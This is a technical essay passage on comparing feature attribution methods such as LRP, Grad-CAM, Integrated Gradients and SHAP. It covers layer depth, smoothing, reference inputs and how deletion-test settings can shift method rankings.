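In Rao and colleagues' main experiments, LRP localized well at the input, the middle and the final layer. In nearly all convolutional layers, they used the rule that follows only positive contributions. When they varied γ, the setting that gives positive weights extra influence, localization was poor at values of 0.01 or less, particularly at the input. Higher values, including the common choice of 0.25, worked well at all three layers.

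Rao and colleagues explain LRP's success in a way that makes it less impressive. At the final layer, even γ = 0 works well, as does input times gradient. If the backward pass then follows only positive contributions, each share of relevance keeps its sign all the way to the pixels, so positive relevance at the input lies roughly where it did at the final layer. LRP at the input formally explains the whole network, but with a large γ its localization score depends heavily on the classification head, and the map leaves out the negative contributions of the layers before the head.

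LRP's good result on the disconnected grids depends on how the network is written. Rao and colleagues added two neurons that collect the activations of the disconnected images and cancel each other out, much like the x₂ terms in network B, and nearly all of LRP's credit moved to those images.

### Smoothing the map

Rao and colleagues also improved the gradient methods while still applying them at the input. They blur the finished map with a Gaussian kernel, which gives each pixel a weighted average of the credit around it.

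For example, suppose four neighbouring pixels on a dog have credits of +5, −4, +3 and −2, and four pixels on the lawn have +5, −5, +4 and −4. The dog holds 8 of the 17 units of positive credit, or 47%. If the credits within each group are added up first, the dog has +2 and the lawn has 0, so the dog holds all of the positive credit. The order matters, because taking absolute values before adding would give the dog 14 and the lawn 18, and the benefit would disappear.

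On VGG19, localization improved as the kernel grew. With the widest kernel (257 pixels), Integrated Gradients at the input scored higher than Grad-CAM at the final layer, even though Integrated Gradients explained the full network. The two methods also began to succeed and fail on the same images. The table shows the rank correlation between the localization scores of Grad-CAM at the final layer and those of each smoothed method at the input.

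| Method and network | No smoothing | 9 pixels | 17 | 33 | 65 | 129 | 257 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, VGG19 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Integrated Gradients, ResNet-152 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Input times gradient, VGG19 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Input times gradient, ResNet-152 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

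Input times gradient barely gains on ResNet-152. Rao and colleagues suspected batch normalization, which VGG19 lacks, so they tested a version of VGG19 that has it, and the gain vanished there too. They attribute this to batch normalization centring the next layer's inputs around zero, which makes the signs of the contributions close to random and moves the useful information into the bias terms. Input times gradient assigns no credit to biases, so adding up its credits recovers little. Integrated Gradients still gains on these networks, probably because its credits always add up to the full difference in class score between the photograph and the reference, including the effect of the biases.

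Rao and colleagues recommend their smoothing over SmoothGrad partly because it requires "no selection of hyperparameters". But someone has to choose the width of the kernel, and the best width varied in their own results. Localization on VGG19 was best at 257 pixels, while agreement with Grad-CAM peaked at 129 for Integrated Gradients and at 65 for input times gradient. For their example maps, they used 129 pixels at the input, 17 at the middle layer and 9 at the final one. It would be fairer to say that smoothing needs no extra runs of the network and that the width doesn't have to be chosen precisely. For Integrated Gradients, any width from 65 pixels upwards gives most of the gain.

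The grids also favour wide kernels. Each image in a grid is 224 pixels across, and the score depends only on which of the four images receives the credit. Blurring within an image doesn't affect the score. Only leakage across the borders does, and it lowered the scores slightly on the disconnected grids. The same kernel would be a much bigger problem for someone who wants to know whether the network used a dog's ear or its nose.

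Rao and colleagues compared SmoothGrad with their Gaussian smoothing on VGG11 and ResNet-18. They used the best of several noise levels between 1% and 30% for SmoothGrad and fixed their own kernel at 129 pixels. Gaussian smoothing performed better in every case except input times gradient on ResNet-18. However, they averaged only 15 noisy copies per image for SmoothGrad, and more copies might have improved its results.

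### Depth or coarseness?

Smoothing makes an explanation's map coarser without changing the explanation's depth. If smoothing alone can make Integrated Gradients outperform Grad-CAM, part of Grad-CAM's usual advantage must come from its coarser maps. Running all methods at the final layer cannot show this, because it makes every map both shallow and coarse.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) equalizes only the coarseness of the maps. It uses the pointing game, a localization test that counts a hit when the brightest pixel of a map falls on the object. In a coarse map, hundreds of pixels can tie for brightest, and the standard software counts a hit if any of them is on the object. For LIME on VGG-16, a typical tie involved about 1,100 pixels. The experiment therefore averaged every map over the same cells of 16 by 16 pixels and scored 565 photographs again. KernelSHAP in the table is a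 sampling version of SHAP.

| Method | VGG-16, before → after | ViT-B/16, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.738 → 0.812 | 0.361 → 0.382 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.770 → 0.860 | 0.513 → 0.543 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.782 → 0.915 | 0.706 → 0.835 |
| LRP with the γ-rule | 0.692 → 0.908 | 0.873 → 0.968 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.830 → 0.920 | not tested |
| LIME | 0.972 → 0.899 | 0.897 → 0.786 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.954 → 0.894 | 0.961 → 0.903 |

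On VGG-16, LRP had the lowest score before the change and came within 0.02 of the best afterwards. LIME lost its lead. SmoothGrad almost caught up with Grad-CAM, even though Grad-CAM still ran at the last convolutional layer and SmoothGrad at the input. Integrated Gradients remained 0.06 behind Grad-CAM, exactly as before, so coarseness doesn't explain all the differences between methods. Cells of 16 pixels may also be too small for Integrated Gradients, which needed a wide kernel in the grid experiments.

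Giving all maps the same number of pixels is a weaker step. *DAVE* (2026), which introduces an attribution method for vision transformers, enlarges coarse maps to the size of the photograph before scoring them, but the coarse maps are still smooth and the fine ones still noisy. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) instead adds up pixel credits within each cell of a 14 by 14 grid. It describes this as a matter of fair comparison, though only for a single photograph of a dog and a cat. Adding up credits lets positive and negative ones cancel, so it works like smoothing and helps noisy methods in the same way.

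### Is equal depth the right standard?

Grad-CAM was designed for the last convolutional layer, and it is well known to produce poor maps at the input. A ranking at the input therefore includes a configuration of Grad-CAM that nobody would use. Most of the other methods were designed for pixels, so whichever layer a researcher picks, some methods will run at a layer they weren't designed for.

One option is to treat the layer as another setting and let each method use its best, but a method could then score better by explaining less of the network. Rao and colleagues lean towards this option in their advice to users, leaving the choice of layer to the user's preference. They say that maps from early layers cover more of the network but often localize poorly, while maps from late layers are clear but coarse. Someone content with a coarse map could run Integrated Gradients at the final layer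 instead of Grad-CAM.

The retriever team is asking which regions of the photograph raise the "retriever" score, and that question would settle part of this. A map from the final layer shows which cells of the activation grid raise the score. Treating those cells as regions of the photograph assumes that each describes the part beneath it, when each draws on a much larger area. A cell over the dog may carry information about the lawn, which Grad-CAM would credit to the dog.

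This assumption can fail badly. In *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues ran Grad-CAM on EfficientViT, a transformer in which every cell of the last layer draws on the whole image. On the larger of two versions, Grad-CAM's pointing-game score was 0.55, compared with 0.98 on ResNet-50 and about 0.61 for a randomly chosen pixel. Grid size doesn't explain the low score, because Grad-CAM did well on other networks with the same final grid of 7 by 7 cells.

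However, the team need not exclude Grad-CAM. Its map, once enlarged and laid over the photograph, marks certain regions as important, and the team can test whether they are by changing them and measuring the class score. On this view, the methods can cover different amounts of the network as long as every map is tested the same way at the input. Equal depth matters more when the aim is to learn which method's mathematics works better, because differences in depth then obscure the differences due to the mathematics.

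### The same comparison on vision transformers

Rao and colleagues left vision transformers for future work. The benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues applies 13 methods to the same 1,000 photographs on seven vision transformers and ResNet-50. It does not run the methods at the same depth; Grad-CAM runs at each network's usual late layer, and the gradient methods run at the input. On ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, Grad-CAM scored 0.93 in the pointing game and Integrated Gradients scored 0.64. These scores show what users get from the usual configurations, but part of the gap may again come from the difference in layers.

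A stricter score shrinks Grad-CAM's lead. When Nishankar and colleagues measured the share of credit that fell inside the object's exact outline, Grad-CAM scored 0.51 on Swin-B, compared with a perfect 1.00 in the pointing game. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies when noise is added to the photograph, tied with or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks. The benchmark takes the absolute values of all maps before scoring, so it counts negative evidence from input times gradient as positive, whereas Grad-CAM has already removed its negative evidence.

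It is also unclear which layer of a transformer corresponds to the last convolutional one. ViT-B/16 computes its prediction from a special extra token, so the final outputs for the image patches don't affect the class score, and their gradient is zero. Nishankar and colleagues therefore apply Grad-CAM at the start of the last block. The part of the network being explained then includes a round of attention, whereas on a ResNet it is little more than one linear layer.

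In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) do compare methods at the same network depth, citing Rao and colleagues on fairness. They ran 12 methods at the input and at the final layer of four convolutional networks, and 10 of the 12 on ViT-B/16. They added noise to each photograph 100 times and kept only the pixels that reliably stayed among the highest-scoring ones. They measured how many pixels stayed consistently in or out of that group, and what share of the kept pixels lay in the correct image of a two-by-two grid. Taken together, the two results were generally better at the final layer, which fits the earlier findings. The plain gradient again localized no better than chance at the final layer of ResNet-18, although its nearly constant maps were among the most stable.

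The two studies' results differ sharply for RISE, which covers the photograph with many random masks and averages them, weighted by the class scores they produce. In Rao and colleagues' tests, RISE did poorly at every layer. In Anani and colleagues' tests, it offered the best balance on ViT-B/16, and on ResNet-18 it localized almost perfectly when they kept only the top 10% of pixels. This is probably because RISE spreads some positive credit over the whole image, which lowers its score unless the test applies a threshold. The transformer results come from only one network and 100 grids. They also leave out LRP, the only method that had done well at every depth on convolutional networks, because Anani and colleagues considered it too complex to extend.

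## Do methods with different reference inputs answer the same question?

Two methods applied at the same layer of the same network can still measure from different starting points, called reference inputs. Integrated Gradients lets the user choose the reference input. Input times gradient also has one, but the method's formula fixes it.

### One input, three references

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced Integrated Gradients with this formula for the credit of feature i:

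IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the network's input moves in a straight line from the reference x′ to the input x, and the integral is the average gradient along that line. The credits always add up to the difference between the two outputs, f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

The function f = x₁ · x₂ outputs 6 at the input (2, 3). Its gradient with respect to x₁ is x₂, and its gradient with respect to x₂ is x₁. Each feature's credit is therefore its change from the reference input multiplied by the other feature's average value along the line from the reference input to (2, 3).

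| Reference | Credit of x₁ | Credit of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2 · 1.5 = 3 | 3 · 1 = 3 | 6 |
| (1, 0) | 1 · 1.5 = 1.5 | 3 · 1.5 = 4.5 | 6 |
| (0, 2) | 2 · 2.5 = 5 | 1 · 1 = 1 | 6 |

The output is zero at all three references, so there are always 6 units to explain. The features contribute equally in the first row, x₂ contributes more in the second, and x₁ contributes more in the third. In the third row, x₂ rises only from 2 to 3, so most of the change comes from x₁. All three rows are correct, so which feature matters more depends on what the input is being compared with.

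### What each reference assumes about a missing feature

Sundararajan and colleagues justify using a reference by appealing to how people assign blame, which is by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the supposed cause. But a network can't run with a pixel missing, so some value has to represent the missing pixel. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), by Sturmfels and colleagues, examines the assumptions behind several candidate references.

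- A black image treats a missing pixel as a black one. Since the formula multiplies by xᵢ − xᵢ′, pixels that are black in the photograph get no credit, even if they belong to a killer whale. Any other single colour creates the same blind spot for that colour.
- A blurred copy treats fine detail as missing and keeps the rough colours. It favours pixels that differ from their neighbours.
- An average input gives every missing feature its typical value. The combination may never occur in reality, and the average of many photographs looks like none of them.
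- Sampled references are many inputs drawn at random, often from the training data. The user computes the credits for each and averages them. This treats a missing feature as one that could have had any value found in the data.

Sturmfels and colleagues also consider the valid image that is farthest from the photograph in pixel values. This image has no blind spot, but it represents absence poorly because it contains a lot of information about the original. Blind spots also occur outside images. In a medical model, a reference of zero would give no credit to a blood sugar level of zero, even though that level would be fatal.

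Averaging the credits over sampled references can give a different result from computing the credits once with the average reference. In the example above, averaging the credits for the references (1, 0) and (0, 2) gives 3.25 and 2.75. Averaging the references first gives (0.5, 1), and the credits for that reference are 3 and 2.5. The total also changes, from 6 to 5.5, because the output at (0.5, 1) is 0.5.

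Sturmfels and colleagues don't find a best reference, and the retriever team's choice shows why a general answer is unlikely. The team used a blurred copy of the photograph to find out whether VGG16 relies on the dog or on the lawn. The lawn is still green in the blurred copy, so if the network recognises retrievers partly by a green background, that colour will get almost no credit, and the map could wrongly suggest that the lawn doesn't matter. The blurred copy is suitable for testing whether the network uses the texture of grass and fur, but a sample of photographs with other backgrounds would be better for testing whether it uses the lawn as a whole.

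### References that come with the method

*Carefully choose the baseline* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022) uses a linear model to show how easily a reference goes unnoticed. If y is the sum of the terms wᵢxᵢ, feature i contributes wᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′) relative to a reference input x′. The seemingly obvious answer, wᵢxᵢ, is the special case in which every xᵢ′ is zero.

Only some methods leave this choice to the user. DeepLIFT, which appears in the table below, passes differences from a reference backwards through the network, much as LRP passes relevance.

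| Method | Reference | What sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT | One input | The user |
| SHAP | One input or a sample of inputs | The user |
| Input times gradient, LRP with the ε-rule | An input of zeros | The formula |
| Layer-CAM | Activations of zero at the chosen layer | The formula |
| Plain gradient, SmoothGrad | None | |

An input of zeros can mean different things on different networks. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, point out that normalising the inputs by subtracting their means makes zero stand for the average state. For an image classifier with inputs prepared this way, input times gradient measures from an average colour instead of black. Whoever wrote the preprocessing code has changed the question the method answers, probably without intending to.

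The entry for Layer-CAM comes from *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (Cui and Fan, 2026), which shows that input times gradient is Integrated Gradients with a zero reference and a single step. It uses the gradient at the input in place of the average gradient along the line from the reference to the input. Layer-CAM does much the same with a layer's activations, so its reference is a layer whose activations are all zero. There may be no image that produces these activations. Even a black image usually activates some neurons, because of the biases.

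Cui and Fan avoid this by choosing a reference image first and passing it through the early layers. They then use the resulting activations as the reference for the later layers. This also helps with comparisons at equal depth, because the method can move to a deeper layer without changing the two images being compared.

### Four references for one climate prediction

Mamalakis and colleagues tested how much the reference matters, using a network that takes a map of one year's surface temperatures as input. The data came from 80 runs of a climate model covering 1850 to 2100. From a single run's map of 10,512 pixels, the network estimates the global mean temperature averaged over all the runs, so it has to ignore chance variation such as El Niño. The network has only two hidden layers, with eight and five neurons, and its average error on the ten test runs was about 0.07°C.

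They then explained one prediction, 15.4°C for the simulated year 2022, with Integrated Gradients and with Deep SHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks.

| Reference map | Output for the reference | Sum of the credits | Regions with the most credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0°C everywhere | about 0°C | 15.4°C | Most of the zone between 55°S and 55°N, part of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | 1.3°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
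| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | Northern Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18°C | −2.6°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |

The first row explains why the planet isn't at freezing point, which is mainly because of the heat stored in the tropics and subtropics. The second explains what made 2022 warmer than the late nineteenth century. The Himalayas matter a great deal in the second row but little in the first, and the deep tropics hardly matter outside the first row. The last two rows explain why 2022 was cooler than 2025 and cooler than the end of the century.

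The reference can also determine what a researcher can discover. The simulated year 2025 had a strong El Niño pattern in the eastern tropical Pacific, so that region differed a lot between the two maps. The region got little credit, which suggests that the network had learned to disregard El Niño. The map measured from 0°C couldn't have isolated this.

For each reference, Integrated Gradients and Deep SHAP gave almost identical maps. Changing the method made much less difference than changing the reference. Mamalakis and colleagues warn that this is probably because the network was simple and the task nearly linear, so a large image classifier might behave differently. Even so, methods should be compared using the same reference, as they advise, or differences between references will look like differences between methods.

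They limit part of their argument to regression, the prediction of a quantity such as temperature. They say that in classification the classes already supply the contrast, so a single reference without any information should be enough. This is doubtful for image classifiers. One could argue that black, blurred and random images all carry no information, yet they produce different maps. And when the softmax is removed, as Alber recommends, the class score contains no comparison with other classes, so the reference supplies the only contrast.

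### How much disagreement is due to the reference?

*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (Koenen and Wright, 2024) examines this question across many methods, using tabular data. It groups the methods by how they measure an effect. Plain gradients measure sensitivity. A second group measures effects relative to a built-in reference, a third relative to a reference the user chooses, and a fourth, based on Shapley values, relative to the average prediction over many references.

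Koenen and Wright generated data in which the output was a sum of 12 separate effects plus noise, so they knew each feature's true effect in every case. They trained networks on such data 200 times and correlated each feature's credits with its true effects across 1,000 test cases. When they centred continuous features on zero and encoded categories in a standard way, most methods agreed well with the true effects and with one another. The exceptions were plain gradients and LRP's αβ-rule, of which α1β0 is one case. Methods with a built-in reference also became less reliable when the effects were not linear. Koenen and Wright conclude that disagreement is "mainly caused by different baselines".

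However, their measure favours this conclusion, because correlation ignores constant shifts, and in a linear model a new reference changes each feature's credits by a constant. Suppose y = x₁ + x₂, where x₁ has a mean of 0 and x₂ has a mean of 2. For the case (1, 2.5), a zero reference gives credits of 1 and 2.5, and the mean reference gives 1 and 0.5. A reader would therefore name x₂ as the more important feature under the zero reference and x₁ under the mean reference. Yet over many cases, the two sets of credits for x₂ correlate perfectly, since they always differ by 2. Koenen and Wright acknowledge that the methods still disagree on rankings, and say that the most relevant feature under one reference may be irrelevant under another.

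The simulated data also had no interactions between features. In the product x₁ · x₂, the credit for x₁ is x₁x₂/2 when the reference is (0, 0) and x₁ + x₁x₂/2 when it is (0, 2). The difference is x₁, which varies from case to case, so the correlation would no longer be perfect. Image classifiers have many interactions. The study is therefore good evidence that the reference explains much of the disagreement on simple tabular data, but it doesn't show how much the reference explains on photographs.

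A second simulation by Koenen and Wright is more relevant to ranking methods. They generated 20 features, only half of which affected the output, and checked whether the ten features each method credited most were the ones that did. Plain gradients, which had failed the first test, were almost perfect on linear effects and categories, while methods with a single average reference had clear weaknesses despite doing well in the first test. Average-reference methods give almost no credit to a feature that happens to be close to its reference value in a given case, however much the network relies on it in general. Gradients avoid this problem for linear effects because the gradient is the same in every case. So plain gradients can come last or near the top depending on whether the user wants to know what a feature contributed to a particular prediction or whether the network uses it at all.

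### Can attribution error rank the methods?

Cui and Fan propose a test that takes the reference into account. They add up the credits, compare the total with f(x) − f(x′), and call the gap the attribution error. They prefer this to the usual faithfulness and localization tests.

They applied it to DETR, a network that finds objects in photographs and draws boxes around them. The reference's output matters for DETR because the network predicts boxes even for a completely black image. They compared Integrated Gradients with ODAM, an adaptation of Layer-CAM for object detectors. On 1,194 photographs, the error for class probabilities was 0.98 for ODAM and 0.27 for Integrated Gradients at the same layer. At a layer closer to the output, the error of Integrated Gradients fell to 0.03. Integrated Gradients was more accurate but slower, taking 169 minutes at the shared layer compared with 3 minutes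 for ODAM.

Cui and Fan admit that comparing the two isn't strictly appropriate, because their references differ. All their experiments use a black image as the reference, whereas ODAM's built-in reference is a layer of zeros. If they used the black image's output to calculate ODAM's error, as they appear to have done, part of that error comes from the mismatch in references.

A result on VGG points to another cause, which is that Layer-CAM discards negative gradients. At the first of five stages, its error was 288, compared with 9.3 for a version that keeps negative gradients and 0.18 for Integrated Gradients, so most of Layer-CAM's error there came from discarding them. Its designers did this on purpose because they wanted a map of supporting evidence, and such a map doesn't have to add up to the change in output.

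A more basic weakness of attribution error is that it checks only the total. At the input (2, 3) with the reference (0, 0), credits of 3 and 3 have no error, and so do credits of 6 and 0, or 100 and −94. A method that gave the entire difference to the top-left pixel of every photograph would get a perfect score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves completeness for both SHAP and Integrated Gradients, so the test can't distinguish between them, apart from numerical inaccuracy.

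Software approximates the integral with a sum over a number of steps, and the attribution error is useful for measuring the resulting inaccuracy. In Cui and Fan's version, the credits for the product example add up to 12 with one step, 9 with two and about 6.2 with 32, when the correct total is 6. A large attribution error is a good reason to add steps or to distrust a map, but a small one doesn't show that the credit went to the right features.

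### Ranking answers to different questions

If two maps differ because one uses 1850–1880 as its reference and the other uses 2070–2100, it makes no sense to ask which is more accurate. A scoring test would still rank one higher, perhaps because its reference happens to resemble the test's replacement value. A researcher might then recommend one method over the other even though both worked correctly.

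Higgs and colleagues could check this directly because they trained a small network to forecast a system whose equations are known. The system, Lorenz-63, consists of three equations with chaotic solutions. They calculated the true gradients from the equations alone and put them into the formulas for the plain gradient, input times gradient and Integrated Gradients, which gave three correct explanations of the same system. Each explanation correlated with the group of methods it was meant to match. The plain gradient's credits were almost uncorrelated with those of input times gradient and its relatives (correlations between −0.08 and 0.02). So complete knowledge of the system didn't produce one correct map, and the plain gradient would have looked useless if scored against the answer for input times gradient.

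The check is partly circular, since Higgs and colleagues built each correct answer from a method's own formula. By that standard, any procedure could have a question that its output answers correctly, and no method could be wrong. The defence that a method answers a different question should count only when someone can state that question without describing the procedure. "What made 2022 warmer than 1850–1880?" meets that condition, because a climate scientist might ask it without having heard of Integrated Gradients. LRP's α1β0-rule does less well, because it is hard to say what its map shows without repeating the rule. Koenen and Wright mention an interpretation in which the rule's reference is a point where the output is zero, but the user doesn't choose or see that point.

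A clearly stated question can still be a bad one. The map with 0°C everywhere was unlike anything in the network's training data. The network's output for that map was close to 0°C, which is sensible but was not guaranteed. Higgs and colleagues note that, in its long-run behaviour, the Lorenz system never visits the state in which all three variables are zero. Researchers can therefore criticise a reference as unrealistic or irrelevant to the application, but this is a criticism of the question and applies equally to every method that uses the same reference.

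### What remains when the reference is the same

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (2019) proves that occlusion, input times gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT all give the exact Shapley values for a linear model if the reference is zero. If these methods disagree when they all use a zero reference, the cause must be that the network isn't linear.

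Some of these disagreements arise because one method is wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues use a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2, the gradient is zero, so input times gradient gives x no credit, even though x is the only feature and raising it from 0 to 2 changed the output by 1. Integrated Gradients correctly gives x a credit of 1. Both methods measure from zero, so ranking Integrated Gradients higher is fair here, at least for someone who wants to explain the change in output.

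Other disagreements have no correct resolution. Let f be the smaller of x₁ and x₂, with the input (1, 3) and the reference (0, 0). The output rises from 0 to 1. Along the straight line from the reference to the input, x₁ is always the smaller, so Integrated Gradients gives it all the credit. SHAP switches the features to their input values one at a time, in both orders, and averages the results. Switching the first feature changes nothing, because the other is still zero, and switching the second raises the output to 1. Each feature is second in one of the two orders, so each gets 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed Integrated Gradients, call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result. On the product x₁ · x₂, however, the two methods give the same credits from all three references.

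The two methods also run the network on different inputs. If the retriever team used its blurred copy as the reference for both, Integrated Gradients would run VGG16 on the whole photograph at intermediate levels of sharpness, while SHAP would run it on patchworks of sharp and blurred segments. VGG16 may respond to the edges between segments, which are in neither the photograph nor the reference.

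When references are sampled, there is also more than one way to replace a missing feature. Sarpong and Commey distinguish a marginal version of the Shapley value, which replaces the feature regardless of the others, from a conditional one, which takes into account what the known features reveal about it. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data, both being 0 half the time and 2 the other half, and the model outputs x₁. For the input (2, 2), the output is 1 above average. The marginal version gives x₁ the whole unit. The conditional version gives each feature 0.5, because knowing x₂ is enough to predict the output. The marginal version shows which features the model uses and the conditional version shows which are informative about its output, so they again answer different questions, even though the data and the total are identical.

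A shared reference input helps least when comparing LRP with other methods. In the experiment by Higgs and colleagues, input times gradient correlated at 0.95 with LRP's ε- and γ-rules but only at 0.68 with the α1β0-rule, although they place all of these methods in the same group. The reference also played no part in the different explanations for networks A and B. Such differences come from the propagation rule or from how the network was built.

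## Does the scoring test itself favour some methods?

Even if a comparison uses the same network, layer and reference input for every method, the ranking may depend on how the researcher scores the maps. Scoring tests have their own settings, and nobody can say which settings are right without a correct explanation to check against. Most of the evidence concerns the deletion test, one of the most popular faithfulness tests.

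### The deletion test, step by step

1. Rank the pixels by their credit, highest first, and divide them into groups of equal size.
2. Overwrite the first group with the replacement value, run the network and record its output.
3. Overwrite the next group as well, and continue until nothing is left of the image.
4. Plot the outputs against the number of overwritten pixels and calculate the area under the curve.

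A small area is good, because it means that the output fell quickly once the highest-scoring pixels were gone.

A linear model with output 3x₁ + x₂ gives 7 for the input (1, 4). Input times gradient gives credits of 3 and 4, so the test replaces x₂ first. With a replacement value of zero, the output falls from 7 to 3 and then to 0, and the area is 6.5. The plain gradient gives credits of 3 and 1, so the test replaces x₁ first. The output then falls from 7 to 4 and then to 0, and the area is 7.5. Input times gradient scores better because its area is smaller.

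Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, describe the choices that this procedure leaves open:

- The group size determines the cost. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels takes 50,176 runs of the network if the pixels go one at a time, but only 224 runs in groups of 224. Very large groups give a coarse curve that hides differences between methods.
- The replacement value has to suit the images. Black may work for ordinary photographs, but on images with a black background it can leave the output unchanged.
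- Normalization puts maps from different methods on a similar scale. Rescaling doesn't change the order of the pixels, so it can't change the area under the curve unless it includes a step such as taking absolute values.
- Aggregation turns the curve into one number. Instead of the area, some researchers calculate the correlation between the outputs and the credits of the groups, which takes the size of the credits into account as well as their order.

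Tests can even differ in which pixels they replace first. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), which introduces the attribution method SEAMS, replaces the least relevant pixels first, so a large area under the curve is good. It stops after replacing 90% of the pixels and uses only images that the network classified correctly.

### Searching the settings for a winner

Wickstrøm and colleagues studied how much a researcher could gain by choosing the settings to suit a favoured method. They compared LRP, the plain gradient and KernelSHAP, using a ResNet18 on ImageNet photographs and LeNet, a much smaller network, on three sets of small greyscale images: MNIST (digits), FashionMNIST (clothes) and PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-rays).

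The settings were limited to those common in the literature: three group sizes, three kinds of replacement (Gaussian noise, uniform noise or blurring), and maps with or without normalization. That makes 18 combinations per dataset, or effectively nine if the normalization only rescaled the maps. The score was always the area under the curve.

Switching from uniform noise to blurring changed which method ranked first on MNIST. With uniform noise, the plain gradient had the lowest area (20.23), followed by KernelSHAP (23.94) and LRP (25.19). With blurring, LRP had the lowest area (19.31), followed by the gradient (22.96) and KernelSHAP (24.87).

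They then ran two kinds of search. The first looked for the settings that gave a single method its best score, and it reduced LRP's area on MNIST from 25.20 to 7.86. The second looked for settings that favoured one method over the other two, by maximizing the difference between its score and the sum of theirs. The table shows which method came first after the second kind of search, and by how much.

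| Dataset | Usual settings | Search for LRP | Search for the gradient | Search for KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Gradient, by 3.71 | LRP, by 8.44 | Gradient, by 7.68 | Gradient, by 1.81 |
| FashionMNIST | Gradient, by 2.63 or 5.80 | Gradient, by 0.67 | Gradient, by 5.53 | Gradient, by 5.53 |
| PneumoniaMNIST | LRP, by 0.75 | LRP, by 1.77 | Gradient, by 0.38 | KernelSHAP, by 0.40 |
| ImageNet | Gradient, by 3.79 | Gradient, by 4.09 | Gradient, by 19.58 | Gradient, by 0.45 |

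FashionMNIST has two starting margins because the published tables give different scores for KernelSHAP under the usual settings. The score is 18.28 in the table for the first search and 21.45 in the tables for the second. The gradient leads either way, but the first score puts KernelSHAP clearly ahead of LRP (21.46), while the second puts them level.

On PneumoniaMNIST, each of the three methods can win. Two of those wins are by about 0.4 on scores near 20, measured on 500 images, so they could be due to chance. The MNIST result is stronger evidence because LRP went from last place to a lead of more than 8.

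On ImageNet, the gradient method ranked first throughout, and Wickstrøm and colleagues conclude that there was less room for manipulation, but their remedy gives reason to doubt this.

### Averaging the ranks

The remedy, which they call Mean Resilience Rank, is to run the test with every permitted setting and average each method's ranks:

rₘ = (1/|A|) · Σₐ Rₘ(a)/M

Here A is the set of permitted settings and M is the number of methods. Rₘ(a) is method m's rank under setting a, from 0 for the smallest area to M − 1 for the largest. With three methods, each setting contributes 0, 0.33 or 0.67. A lower average is better.

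| Method | MNIST | FashionMNIST | PneumoniaMNIST | ImageNet | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Plain gradient | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.31 |

The gradient has the worst average on ImageNet, even though it won under the usual settings and after all three searches. An average of 0.41 means it did not come first in at least 60% of the settings. The search missed those settings because it maximized a difference in scores, which doesn't guarantee first place. A researcher who wanted LRP to win on ImageNet could probably have found settings where it did by checking the ranks directly.

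LRP's overall lead over KernelSHAP is too small to mean much, especially because the table contains an error. Each dataset's three values should add up to 1, but those for PneumoniaMNIST add up to 0.91.

Averaging makes it pointless to pick one convenient setting, but it takes up to 18 times as many test runs, and the researcher still decides which settings to allow. Wickstrøm and colleagues warn that a badly chosen set could make manipulation easier. They also note that the ranks depend on which methods are compared. Suppose method A beats method B in two of three settings, so A has the better average. Then two more methods are added, which rank below both A and B in the two settings A won but between B and A in the third. If 0 is the best rank, A's ranks are now 0, 0 and 3 and B's are 1, 1 and 0, so B has the better average, although neither method's maps or scores have changed.

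### Why the replacement value matters so much

In the linear example, replacing both features with −1 instead of 0 reverses the result. The output goes from 7 to 1 to −4 in the gradient's order and from 7 to 2 to −4 in the order of input times gradient, so the gradient now has the smaller area. A value of −1 is realistic because networks often receive images with the average colour subtracted, which makes dark pixels negative.

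In a linear model, replacing feature i with the value r lowers the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − r), where wᵢ is the feature's weight. The best deletion order therefore starts with the feature for which this product is largest. Integrated Gradients assigns each feature this same product as credit when its reference is r, so the deletion test favours methods whose reference input matches the test's replacement value.

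Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, proved that input times gradient, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE are all optimal on a linear model when r = 0. They also claim that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are optimal when the test adds uniform noise between 0 and 1 to the removed pixels, but this doesn't follow from their definitions. Such noise raises each removed pixel by 0.5 on average, so in the example the output rises from 7 to 8.5 if x₁ goes first and to 7.5 if x₂ goes first. The gradient removes x₁ first, which is the worse order because a smaller area is better. It would be the best order if the test subtracted the noise. Their general conclusion still holds, as the replacement value of −1 shows.

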